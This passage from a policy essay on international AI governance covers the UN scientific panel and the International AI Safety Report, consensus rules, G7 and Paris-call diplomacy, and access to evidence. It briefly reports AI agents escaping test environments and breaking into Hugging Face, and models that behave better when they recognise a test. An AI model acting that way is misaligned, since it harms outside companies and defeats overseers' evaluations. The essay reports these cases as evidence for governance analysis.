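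The UN panel has no comparable patron. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, note in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue also received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The resolution requires donations to be public but does not limit their size or bar AI developers from donating.

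A donor could influence the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without changing its text, by paying for work on one subject and not another. In July the panel listed many possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. Its first brief, in September, was on the loss of control over AI agents, which was not on that list. The panel evidently could still change its priorities when events required it, but it might not be able to if most of its money came with conditions.

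### Deadlines

The British wanted the first Safety Report before the next AI summit, and the writers delivered an interim version in six months. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less time, under five months from its members' appointment to publication, which is why it called its report preliminary. The panel plans its next annual report for the Dialogue in May 2027.

Writers with so little time can summarise studies, but they can hardly work out what a training halt would cost. That would take economic modelling that may not exist yet, and they are allowed to use only existing research.

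A slower timetable also has a drawback, because the technology keeps advancing. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, which is a three- to eightfold increase in a year. If a review proposed a threshold based on task length, new models might be far above it by the next edition. An IPCC cycle takes at least five years, and even at the slower rate of doubling, the length would increase more than 300-fold in that time. The trend may well not last that long, but a slow assessment is poorly suited to setting a numerical threshold. It could still usefully consider whether there should be thresholds at all, who should set them and how often they should change. The UN panel's power to issue short briefs between annual reports is a sensible compromise.

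### Government approval

Governments do not approve either AI report before publication. The UN resolution lets the General Assembly hear from the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, and the panel wrote that it had "full discretion" over the content. The Assembly keeps some leverage because it may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to offend too many governments. That leverage is much weaker than a veto, and a single hostile government could not use it to remove a sentence about thresholds.

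Sponsors with stronger control can cut material from a review, as governments did at the IPCC. In April 2014, government representatives met in Berlin to approve the summary of its report on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the lead authors of the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the report's co-chairs that governments would accept the summary's passage on that subject only if the authors took out whatever made any one government uncomfortable, and that almost three-quarters of the text was removed. Governments also removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary. The evidence remained public in the full chapters, but ministers are much more likely to read the summary.

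A serious argument for approval is that it commits governments to the findings politically, though not legally. Pouget and colleagues add that governments find it easier to build approved findings into national and international policy, and that the officials involved carry what they have learned into other negotiations. IPCC authors also guard against distortion by attending the approval session, where they can reject wording that their chapters do not support. This makes it easier for governments to delete a true statement than to insert a false one.

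A sponsor's conditions can still allow some important statements. In 2018, governments approved an IPCC summary that said global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The sentence only describes what a goal requires and recommends nothing, yet many governments later adopted 2050 as their own target.

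Reviewers of AI might hope to write a similar sentence about thresholds, for instance that halting development at a certain level reduces the chance of a certain kind of accident by a certain amount. At present they have nothing to base it on. Climate scientists had decades of measurements and models behind their date, whereas the UN panel described the evidence on how well AI governance works in practice as "thin". Governments would have an easy excuse to strike out a claim with so little support. During line-by-line approval, they would probably also strike out the remark about developer goodwill and any chart of which countries' laboratories had passed a threshold.

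IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, uses a milder form of government approval. Its member states help decide an assessment's scope and questions at the start, and they usually examine the summary less closely than IPCC governments do. A similar process for AI would let governments formally ask about a training halt and give scientists more freedom in how they answered, but it would still be slower than the present UN process.

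### Is the ban on recommendations worth its cost?

Supporters of the ban on policy recommendations argue that it protects a review's credibility. Pouget and colleagues think an assessment should address policymakers' problems without prescribing solutions, so that it stays scientifically credible and out of global politics. The question of when governments should act shows why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. No experiment can show which mistake is worse, because that depends on how much risk a society will accept and what it is willing to give up, and computer scientists have no special authority on either.

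Supporters also say that the ban on recommendations keeps states inside the review. It seems to help keep China in but, for now, to do almost nothing to bring the United States back. The United States rejected both reviews even though neither could recommend anything. China backed both but did not sign the September call for control, which makes demands. China may have had other reasons for not signing, and two countries are not much evidence. Still, it would probably have been less willing to support a Safety Report that recommended compulsory inspection of laboratories.

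The argument against a ban on policy advice is that it leaves the main decision unaddressed, which most hurts the countries with the least expertise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A minister in such a country who receives a neutral description of thresholds still has to decide whether to support a halt. If the scientists may not advise her, company lobbyists and the diplomats of larger states will be the most eager to do so.

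Recommendations can also work quickly. An Australian parliamentary committee sent early recommendations on AI to the prime minister on 12 October 2026, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. On 10 November the government announced mandatory requirements for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation, and said they were in line with the committee's advice. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. It proposes giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems, and suggests that laboratories training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. None of this changes the law by itself, and the government may have been planning to act anyway, but the committee gave ministers specific proposals to accept or reject.

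Australia's committee is only partly comparable to an international panel. It could recommend freely because it advises one government, which answers to voters and can legislate. But few frontier training runs happen in Australia or Britain, so neither parliament could do much to stop one. An international panel that recommended a halt would need the agreement of the two countries where most of the training takes place, and it would have no way to get it.

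On balance, the ban is defensible where it stops scientists from making the final judgement about acceptable risk. It does harm when scientists become more cautious than either mandate requires and also avoid comparing policies.

### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is for reviewers to set out options and their consequences. On thresholds, they could compare three policies: developers decide for themselves when to stop, outside experts test models before release, or training halts until outside experts are satisfied. For each policy, they could estimate the delay, the cost, the dangers it would catch and how it could be evaded. They could say, for example, that testing before release comes too late if a model escapes control during training, or that a halt in only one country might let laboratories elsewhere take the lead. Neither is a recommendation to governments, so both mandates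 permit such statements if research supports them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something close to this while governments were negotiating the UN resolution. It recommended a working group on capabilities and risks that could supply "possible thresholds" for evaluating both. The General Assembly did not name any working groups in the resolution, but it allowed the panel to create them as needed, so the panel could set up this one without asking permission.

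A list of policy options is not perfectly neutral, because reviewers choose what to leave off. Signed dissents would help to expose such choices. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the Safety Report's procedures, which call for efforts to reach consensus but already allow the report to note dissenting views. Ireland's representative used that right over the interim edition. The UN panel says only in general terms that members need not endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether one member or fifteen doubted the findings on thresholds, or whether the doubters had better evidence or simply worked for developers.

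Publishing members' names with their positions carries some danger, however. Members serve in a personal capacity, but a scientist from an authoritarian state might come under pressure at home to dissent, or might suffer for failing to. The panel could reduce the danger by publishing the reasons for a disagreement and the number of members on each side, and letting each member decide whether to sign. Readers would learn less about motives but would still know how strong the agreement was. The ban also applies to dissents, so a member who disagreed with the majority could dispute its evidence but could not use the panel's report to call for a halt.

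Recommendations would have to come from a separate body with its own mandate, and the UN has had one. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* says that the body, which Guterres set up in 2023, existed to "analyse and advance recommendations" on international governance. It also proposed the scientific panel. A similar group could use the panel's findings on thresholds to recommend what governments should do. If a major power rejected the advice, the scientific report would still stand, and the panel could truthfully say that it had recommended nothing.

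The Global Dialogue does not currently fill this role. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a "non-negotiating format". The scientists may not recommend a halt, and the governments that take up the question at the Dialogue do not negotiate. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a roadmap that governments would negotiate, with a common framework for testing frontier models that the panel would help develop. The resolution leaves a little room for this, because the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. An advisory group would be quicker to create and could speak more plainly, but its advice would carry less weight than a text negotiated by governments.

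Mixed funding makes a review less dependent on one sponsor. Britain pays for and staffs much of the Safety Report, and a future British government could lose interest or start to interfere. Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for a permanent report. They thought the network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had a strong record with similar work but a rather exclusive membership, and the International Science Council had fewer geopolitical associations but weaker funding. A common fund with many donors, a limit on each donor's share and no conditions on the money would make any of the three safer. The General Assembly already requires donations to the UN panel to be public, and it could also limit money from AI developers.

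More donors would not widen the panel's mandate, though. The panel would still not be allowed to tell governments whether a military exemption would ruin a training halt. Only the General Assembly can change the mandate, and it will have an opportunity at the review in its eighty-second session.

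## What does the need for great-power agreement do to recommendations?

A majority in the UN General Assembly could ask its AI panel for recommendations whether or not the United States approved. But recommendations about frontier AI have little effect until the governments that host the laboratories act on them. In many forums where those governments negotiate, including the G7 group of rich democracies, every member must agree to a text.

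### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, a text passes without a vote if nobody objects when the chair asks. A government that dislikes a paragraph can let it through and explain its doubts afterwards, or object and hold up the whole document. UN climate negotiators have worked this way since 1995. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, the economist Scott Barrett (2015) called the practice unusual. A state that dislikes an ordinary treaty can stay out of it.

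Chairs have some discretion over what counts as an objection. At the 2010 Cancún climate conference, the Mexican chair declared the agreements adopted while Bolivia's delegate was still objecting. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023), a study of the climate talks, proposes a gentler method in which the chair openly invites a reluctant state to stand aside, so that the others can go ahead without its support. A chair is very unlikely to overrule the United States or China the way Mexico's overruled Bolivia, but either might agree to stand aside.

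In 1980 Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied fisheries negotiations, described the usual result in his "law of the least ambitious program." When a measure needs the agreement of every significant party and the parties judge it purely on its merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts. Suppose five governments are discussing how long outside experts should test a model before its release, and they would accept at most 90, 60, 60, 30 and 7 days. They will agree on seven days, even though four of them would have accepted 30.

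The fifth government may never have to object. Diplomats who know its position may skip the 30-day proposal and write seven days into the first draft, so a reader of the final document cannot tell that anyone wanted more. The fifth government also has a reason to understate what it would accept, because nobody can check and the others may settle for five days.

Underdal's law has limits. Its own wording makes an exception for trades between governments, so a state that dislikes a testing rule may accept it in return for something else, such as access to another country's chips. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* adds that a number of international bodies decide by some kind of majority vote. It also points out that the law assumes each state will go its own way if the talks fail, when often an earlier arrangement continues. A government has the most power in a negotiation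 when failure would do it little harm. For frontier AI, failure generally leaves each country with its own rules, which suits a state that is ahead and wants few rules.

### Strict agreements and large ones

Governments can stop the least ambitious party from limiting an agreement by leaving it out, but the agreement then covers fewer countries. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would be "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", meaning that either many countries would promise very little or a few would promise a lot.

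His reasoning starts from a country that pays for its own pollution cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, and so would like the others to cut while it does nothing. The more a treaty requires, the more a government saves by staying out, so strict treaties tend to lose members. A treaty that requires almost nothing can keep all its members because nobody gains much by leaving.

AI safety partly resembles cutting carbon dioxide emissions. If one country makes its developers wait three months for test results, its companies bear the delay while people everywhere get the safer model. But a country that hosts laboratories also protects itself by testing. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 attacked American companies as well as foreign ones. A government that understood this would want some testing even if no other country did any, so it may be less tempted to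 leave testing to others than it is with emissions cuts.

Barrett (2018) found that countries will often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even if it asks less of each of them. This finding relies on a less demanding idea of rationality than economists usually assume. He was more critical of the Paris climate agreement and asked whether 195 states had reached consensus only because it required so little. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a good climate treaty would have to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he worried that they might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked agreements for individual gases.

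Governments could negotiate separate AI agreements in the same way, with one on reporting incidents, another on tests for biological misuse and a third on releasing model weights. A state that rejected one might still accept another. For example, the United States has already agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents, so it may object less to sharing incident reports than to joint testing.

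### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a stronger recommendation is worth losing a major power. State A hosts 60% of frontier AI development and will accept a recommendation of strength 2 out of 10. The other states host 40% and will accept a strength of 5. A recommendation's value is its strength multiplied by its coverage, which is the share of development in countries that adopt it.

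If A takes part, everyone adopts the weak text, and the value is 2 × 1.0 = 2. If A stays out, the others adopt the stronger text, and the value is 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the two choices are equally good.

Which text is better depends heavily on A's share of development. If A hosts 50%, the stronger text is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the others should go ahead without A. If A hosts 70%, the stronger text is worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so they should accept the weak one.

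The answer also changes if some of A's companies follow the stronger text without their government. Suppose the companies that do so account for half of A's development. When A's share is 60%, coverage rises from 40% to 70%, and the value is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5.

| A's share of development | A takes part | A stays out | A stays out, but half its companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
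| 60% | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 2 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

With these strengths, the behaviour of A's companies matters more than the exact size of its share. The real shares are also uncertain enough to change the answer. If the American share is 75%, as in the UN panel's figures for computing power, a stronger text without the United States would be worth 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is less than the weak text. If the share is 55%, as in the panel's count of notable models, the stronger text would be worth 5 × 0.45 = 2.25, which is slightly more. Even at 75%, the stronger text would be worth more if companies with over a fifth of American computing power complied.

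Governments can also adopt the weak text with A and the stronger one among themselves. With A's share at 60%, that is worth (2 × 0.6) + (5 × 0.4) = 3.2, more than either text alone. Diplomats often do something like this. It works only if the weak text doesn't stop states from doing more and ministers don't use signing it as an excuse to drop the stronger one.

The model treats strict rules for half the world's laboratories as equal to rules half as strict for all of them. That may be roughly right for incident reporting, where each additional laboratory adds some useful reports, but it is probably wrong for the worst accidents, because a single laboratory outside the rules could cause one. The model also leaves out how companies and states might respond. Strict rules might drive companies to move their work into A, and the other states might accept less than 5 if their own companies had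 to compete with A's. A's position could change too, especially after a serious incident. Finally, the model assumes that everyone who adopts a text obeys it.

Its most important omission is that findings, unlike recommendations, don't need coverage to be useful. A recommendation to test every model before release protects people only where someone carries it out. A finding that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it is as useful to an engineer in California, whose government rejected the review, as to one in Singapore, whose government supported it. So a review gains no coverage by softening its findings to keep A's support. A's absence may reduce the evidence reviewers can collect, but the findings they do reach are no less valuable without A's approval. It therefore makes sense to negotiate recommendations with the major powers and leave the findings to the scientists.

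### France's proposal to the G7

As G7 chair in 2026, France tried to persuade the other members to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. The group would have gathered its own evidence, making it more like an inquiry than either existing AI assessment. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, held two ministerial meetings about it, in September and October. On 4 November she told the French Senate that the attempt had failed, according to a Politico Europe report summarised in UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

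The minister, Le Hénanff, also testified that the United States was not willing to issue a joint statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to the Greek journalist Κουνέλη (2026) in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A White House official told Politico that the proposed body had no clear remit and would create needless bureaucracy.

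It is unclear which assessment the Americans meant. It may have been the risk study by the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House set up for 120 days, according to Reuters' *Le groupe de travail américain sur l'IA trace la voie*. Trump named the head of the Force on 4 October, so its term will end in February 2027 at the earliest. By then the United States will hold the G7 presidency and have more control over the agenda. France wants to resume the talks earlier, in December.

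After the October meeting, France published a presidency summary, which the chair issues in its own name without needing the other members' approval. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), France wrote that G7 members needed a coordinated approach to understanding risks and sharing information about incidents. The summary covered loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological misuse, as well as precautions at every stage of development, including before release. The G7's existing working groups are divided among digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-affairs officials. France mentioned the high-level group only as one option for linking them, and the ministers had only been able to consider it.

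France kept much of its language and gave up the commitment. This outcome does not quite match Underdal's law, which would predict a weak joint text. In the model's terms, the summary has respectable strength but almost no coverage, since it commits nobody to anything. It may still be useful in December, because it gives negotiators a written list of options to start from.

Earlier G7 texts, which the United States did approve, fit the law better. In May, G7 ministers agreed on a joint declaration that covered AI safety, among other subjects (G7, 2026). Le Hénanff said in CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) that, on the energy use of data centres, France had aimed only "to secure recognition that this issue needs to be discussed". She called it "highly ambitious" to expect precise actions from the Americans. So France had lowered its aim to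 what the least enthusiastic member could accept, and counted the result as a success.

The G7 leaders went somewhat further in June. They promised closer coordination on frontier AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how it could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. That work is useful, but it concerns the economic effects of models and did not require any country to open its laboratories. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the leaders' statement on AI a year earlier never used the word "safety". He saw this as part of a wider change among democracies, so the American veto is not the only explanation for weak texts.

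The other six G7 members had a precedent for openly going ahead without the United States. At the Taormina summit in May 2017, the United States said it was still reviewing its climate policy and could not join the consensus. The leaders wrote this into their communiqué, and in the same paragraph the other six reaffirmed their support for the Paris Agreement. The American request to wait for an assessment in 2026 was very similar. A text in which the United States stood aside would have committed six governments, whereas the presidency summary commits none.

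France instead looked for partners outside the G7. On 9 November it launched the Paris call, whose first government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Only Canada and France are G7 members. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain and Japan took part in the launch meeting, where Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Neither country was among the first signatories, though the list remains open. American opposition may have prevented the joint statement, but the other six G7 members were probably not fully united.

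The Paris call resembles the case where some of A's companies comply without their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, although Google, Meta and xAI were not on the first list. The signatories made a commitment more specific than anything France got from the G7. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format.

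Its effect on the strength of the rules is less clear. Signatories also promise to obey safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". An American company could fairly reply that its national authorities have set hardly any binding standards for frontier models, so this promise may require little of it at home. Libnanews notes that the French announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Élysée, the French president's office, includes "verification" among the priorities that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference may be a drafting slip, but an outside reviewer would want verification in the text more than anything else.

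The G7's foreign ministers were meeting in Paris on the day of the launch, with AI safety on the French agenda. *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he would promote innovation in super intelligence and "real accountability" at the UN. If he was also describing US priorities for its G7 presidency in 2027, France's proposal will have a better chance outside the G7 than in it.

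### Two negotiations on military AI

Since 2023, governments have held summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. About 60 states endorsed the texts of the first two, in The Hague and Seoul. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China both declined. None of the texts was binding, but the A Coruña declaration was more specific than the earlier two about human responsibility for weapons, chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

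Barrett's trade between strictness and membership seems to fit this pattern only partly. China endorsed the first text and refused the second, although the second was also mild. The United States endorsed both under Biden and refused the third under Trump, so the change of president may explain its refusal just as well as the wording does. Other governments may simply have hesitated to sign a text that the two largest military powers had rejected.

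The fall from about 60 states to 35 is also a poor measure of how much military AI work the declaration covers. Many of the states that dropped out build no advanced military AI, while a refusal by the United States alone would have removed a large part of the declaration's practical value. Anyone applying the model to a real declaration needs to know who does the work that the text is meant to govern, because the number of participating states doesn't show this.

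Negotiators on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, made the opposite choice and kept the powerful states in the negotiations. Experts from the member states of a UN convention on conventional weapons began informal talks in Geneva in 2014 and formal ones in 2017. They decide by consensus, and the participants include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, all of which are developing the technology.

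In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Hardly anyone disputed either point. Many states wanted a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest, but several military powers argued that existing law was enough. The consensus rule lets objectors block procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. In March 2022, Russia's delegation objected to the agenda, and the experts had to spend part of the session meeting informally.

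Since 2023 the group has had a mandate to draft, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", a term that does not commit states to a treaty. Its report was due by the convention's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said the group's detailed draft was a good enough basis to begin negotiations. By the end of that year, after eight years of formal talks, the experts had still not agreed on the draft.

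In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons. That large majority had been invisible in Geneva, where a single objection was enough to block agreement. But the resolution only scheduled consultations in New York, and no General Assembly vote could oblige Russia to change its weapons. Majority voting lets diplomats record what most governments want, which is useful, but it does not give them control over the states that disagree.

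States have gone outside this convention's consensus process before. In 1996 its members agreed on limited restrictions on landmines, and the next year governments that wanted a ban negotiated their own treaty under Canadian leadership. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. For years the treaty seemed to be an exception to Barrett's prediction, since it was both strict and large. But a strict agreement without the major powers can work for a long time and still be vulnerable to what those powers do. After Russia used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the treaty.

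### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control a new technology through the UN came in June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, license the rest, and inspect every country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

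Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the atomic rules. He thought an agreement without certain punishment would be worthless. The earlier American study on which he based much of the plan had not included such a provision.

The Soviet Union refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered five days later with a proposal that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then discuss controls. He would not give up the veto. Soviet leaders also disliked the inspections and the timetable, because the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage while other countries opened their territory. In December the commission approved its report, based on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet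 Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it never came into force. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Here the sponsor refused to weaken its text, and no agreement was reached. The model would have been misleading. It would have given the plan high strength and coverage of everything outside the Soviet Union, including the United States, the only country with the bomb in 1946. By that measure, the Americans should have gone ahead without the Soviet Union. But the plan depended on nobody else building a bomb in secret, so it had no value unless the Soviet Union joined. A state can be indispensable to an agreement while hosting very little of the technology. China has far less computing power than the United States, and its absence might matter little for an incident-reporting scheme. But it could prevent a limit on training that the United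 States would accept only if China did too.

Baruch's condition on the veto gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse, and his critics have argued that it wrecked the negotiation. But Stalin already had a bomb programme and probably would not have accepted foreign inspectors under any voting rule. A weaker plan might well have failed too, or it might have passed and left the Soviet programme undisturbed. The basic problem, which the diplomats could not negotiate away, was that the United States would not disarm until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union would not allow them until it did.

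In September 1946 the commission's scientific and technical committee, which included a Soviet member, agreed that nothing in the available scientific facts showed that effective control was technically impossible. This finding recommended nothing, so experts from both sides could accept it while their governments fought over the veto, and it remained useful after the plan failed. Diplomats later built a narrower inspection system at the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so they could agree to far stricter rules for others than they accepted for themselves.

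### Can negotiators strengthen a weak text later?

People often defend weak agreements as a start. Governments get used to meeting, scientists collect better evidence, and members tighten the rules when they trust each other more. On this view, France should accept whatever the United States will sign and improve it afterwards.

The ozone agreement is the best case for this. It began with almost no obligations and became one of the strictest in environmental law. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for cooperation on research but set no limits on the chemicals that damaged ozone. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut the use of the main ones by half. In 1990 they decided to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward.

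It helped that scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and that companies were developing substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer members' costs. If members cannot reach consensus on stricter limits for a chemical the protocol already covers, a two-thirds majority can impose them on all members. Above all, the United States, one of the largest producers, wanted strong rules and pressed others to accept them, whereas in frontier AI the largest producer is the most reluctant party.

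The Mediterranean shows the opposite outcome. In 1975 the countries around it agreed on a plan to reduce pollution. They reached consensus by dropping meaningful limits on dumping, and they created no means of enforcing the small targets that remained. They kept meeting and signed further agreements, but this seems to have done little for the sea. Twenty years after the plan, the pollution was worse, and fishing fleets were widely ignoring a separate European ban on long drift nets.

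Economic theory offers some reason to start with fewer members and stricter rules. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow, deep agreements last a long time and broad, shallow ones do not. It also shows that a group can start small and grow. The model is about goods such as a stable climate, and nobody has shown that AI agreements behave the same way, but it weakens the assumption that a weak agreement with many members is the safer way to start.

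The G7 already has a weak AI scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023. Developers voluntarily report how they follow its code of conduct. 春夏冬 found that 19 organisations submitted the first reports in April 2025 and that 31 had reported under a revised version by October 2026. The reports are easier to compare than separate company statements would be, but reporting is still voluntary and developers still describe their own conduct.

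If France accepts a weak text in December, it could ask for terms that make later changes easier. A fixed date for revising the text would force members to reopen it. A common format for incident reports would provide evidence of whether the weak version was working. The most valuable term would let a majority add new types of incident, because the United States could then no longer block every improvement by itself. The United States would be most likely to refuse that term for the same reason.

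## What can a review find out without the absent state's help?

Governments held much of the evidence about the origins of COVID-19 and the downing of flight MH17, and could withhold it from investigators. In frontier AI, companies hold most of the evidence because they train and test the models and store the logs. A government that stays out of a review therefore deprives reviewers of little evidence unless it also stops its companies from cooperating. How easily it could do that depends on what the reviewers want to know.

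| What reviewers want to know | Who holds the evidence | Can the home government block it? |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | The developer before release; afterwards, anyone who can use the model | Yes before release, and sometimes later, but it cannot recall published weights |
| How well the safeguards work | The developer and any testers it admits | Mostly, though outsiders can probe a model that is on sale |
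| How the developer trained the model | The developer | Yes, but developers usually keep this secret anyway |
| How much the developer uses AI in its own research | The developer | Yes, though it rarely needs to, because outsiders cannot see this work |
| What happened in an incident | The developer and the victim | Only partly, because it does not control a foreign victim's records |
| How much computing capacity exists | Data-centre owners, chip makers and power companies | Only partly, because large buildings are hard to hide |
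| What armed forces and spy agencies do with AI | The agencies and their contractors | Yes, almost completely |

Reviewers can learn least about military and classified work. In April 2026 about 50 organisations could use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US National Security Agency was one of them, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Reviewers can learn from press reports that an agency has a model, but not how the agency uses it. European regulators cannot force disclosure either. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European Commission's AI Office, has pointed out that the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

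Outsiders know little about the models that developers keep for themselves. The main model in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, was an internal OpenAI model. Outsiders might never have heard of it without the attack.

### Public documents, open models and satellite photographs

Reviewers can use developers' system cards without anyone's permission. Developers usually publish one with a new model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. They choose the tests and the wording, so a card is most believable where it admits a weakness or reports somebody else's work. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

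Reviewers can also run their own tests on any model whose weights are public. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated in June that such models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). If he is right, reviewers could study abilities that the best closed models had about half a year earlier, even if every laboratory turned them away. They would learn much less about a closed model's safeguards, because each company builds its own.

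Computing capacity is the easiest subject to study from a distance. Analysts can combine satellite photographs of cooling equipment with power permits and chip sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, they estimate that a data centre draws 140 megawatts and that each AI chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The site could then hold 100,000 chips. If each chip really needs 2 kilowatts, it could hold 70,000. An estimate this imprecise can still be useful. Analysts would still not know what the chips were doing, since a building where a company trains a new model looks much the same from above as one where its models answer customers' questions.

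### The British and American institutes

Government testers can learn more than readers of system cards because they choose their own questions and can start before a model is released. AISI tests models this way under voluntary agreements with developers. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

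The American counterpart, CAISI, has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The $10 million figure is probably more accurate for 2026 than Lee and Hedlin's $15 million, since FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also gives $10 million for that fiscal year and the two before it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would provide $20 million a year, but he thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer.

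CAISI has the advantage of working for the government of the country where the companies are. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave the model to American testing bodies but not to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the British out of its testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

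Foreign reviewers gain little from what CAISSI learns, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The centre also lacks a permanent head. The White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, and his successor resigned within months. In November the Associated Press reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared officials might alter or mute the staff's findings. Closer ties could also bring the centre more money and attention, but that would help an international review only if the centre resumed publishing.

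AISI publishes more but does not reveal everything it tests. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had given it their latest models, the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, said the government did not give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A review that relied on AISI might therefore not know which models AISI had not tested.

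### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the most detailed public account of such an incident by people outside the company.

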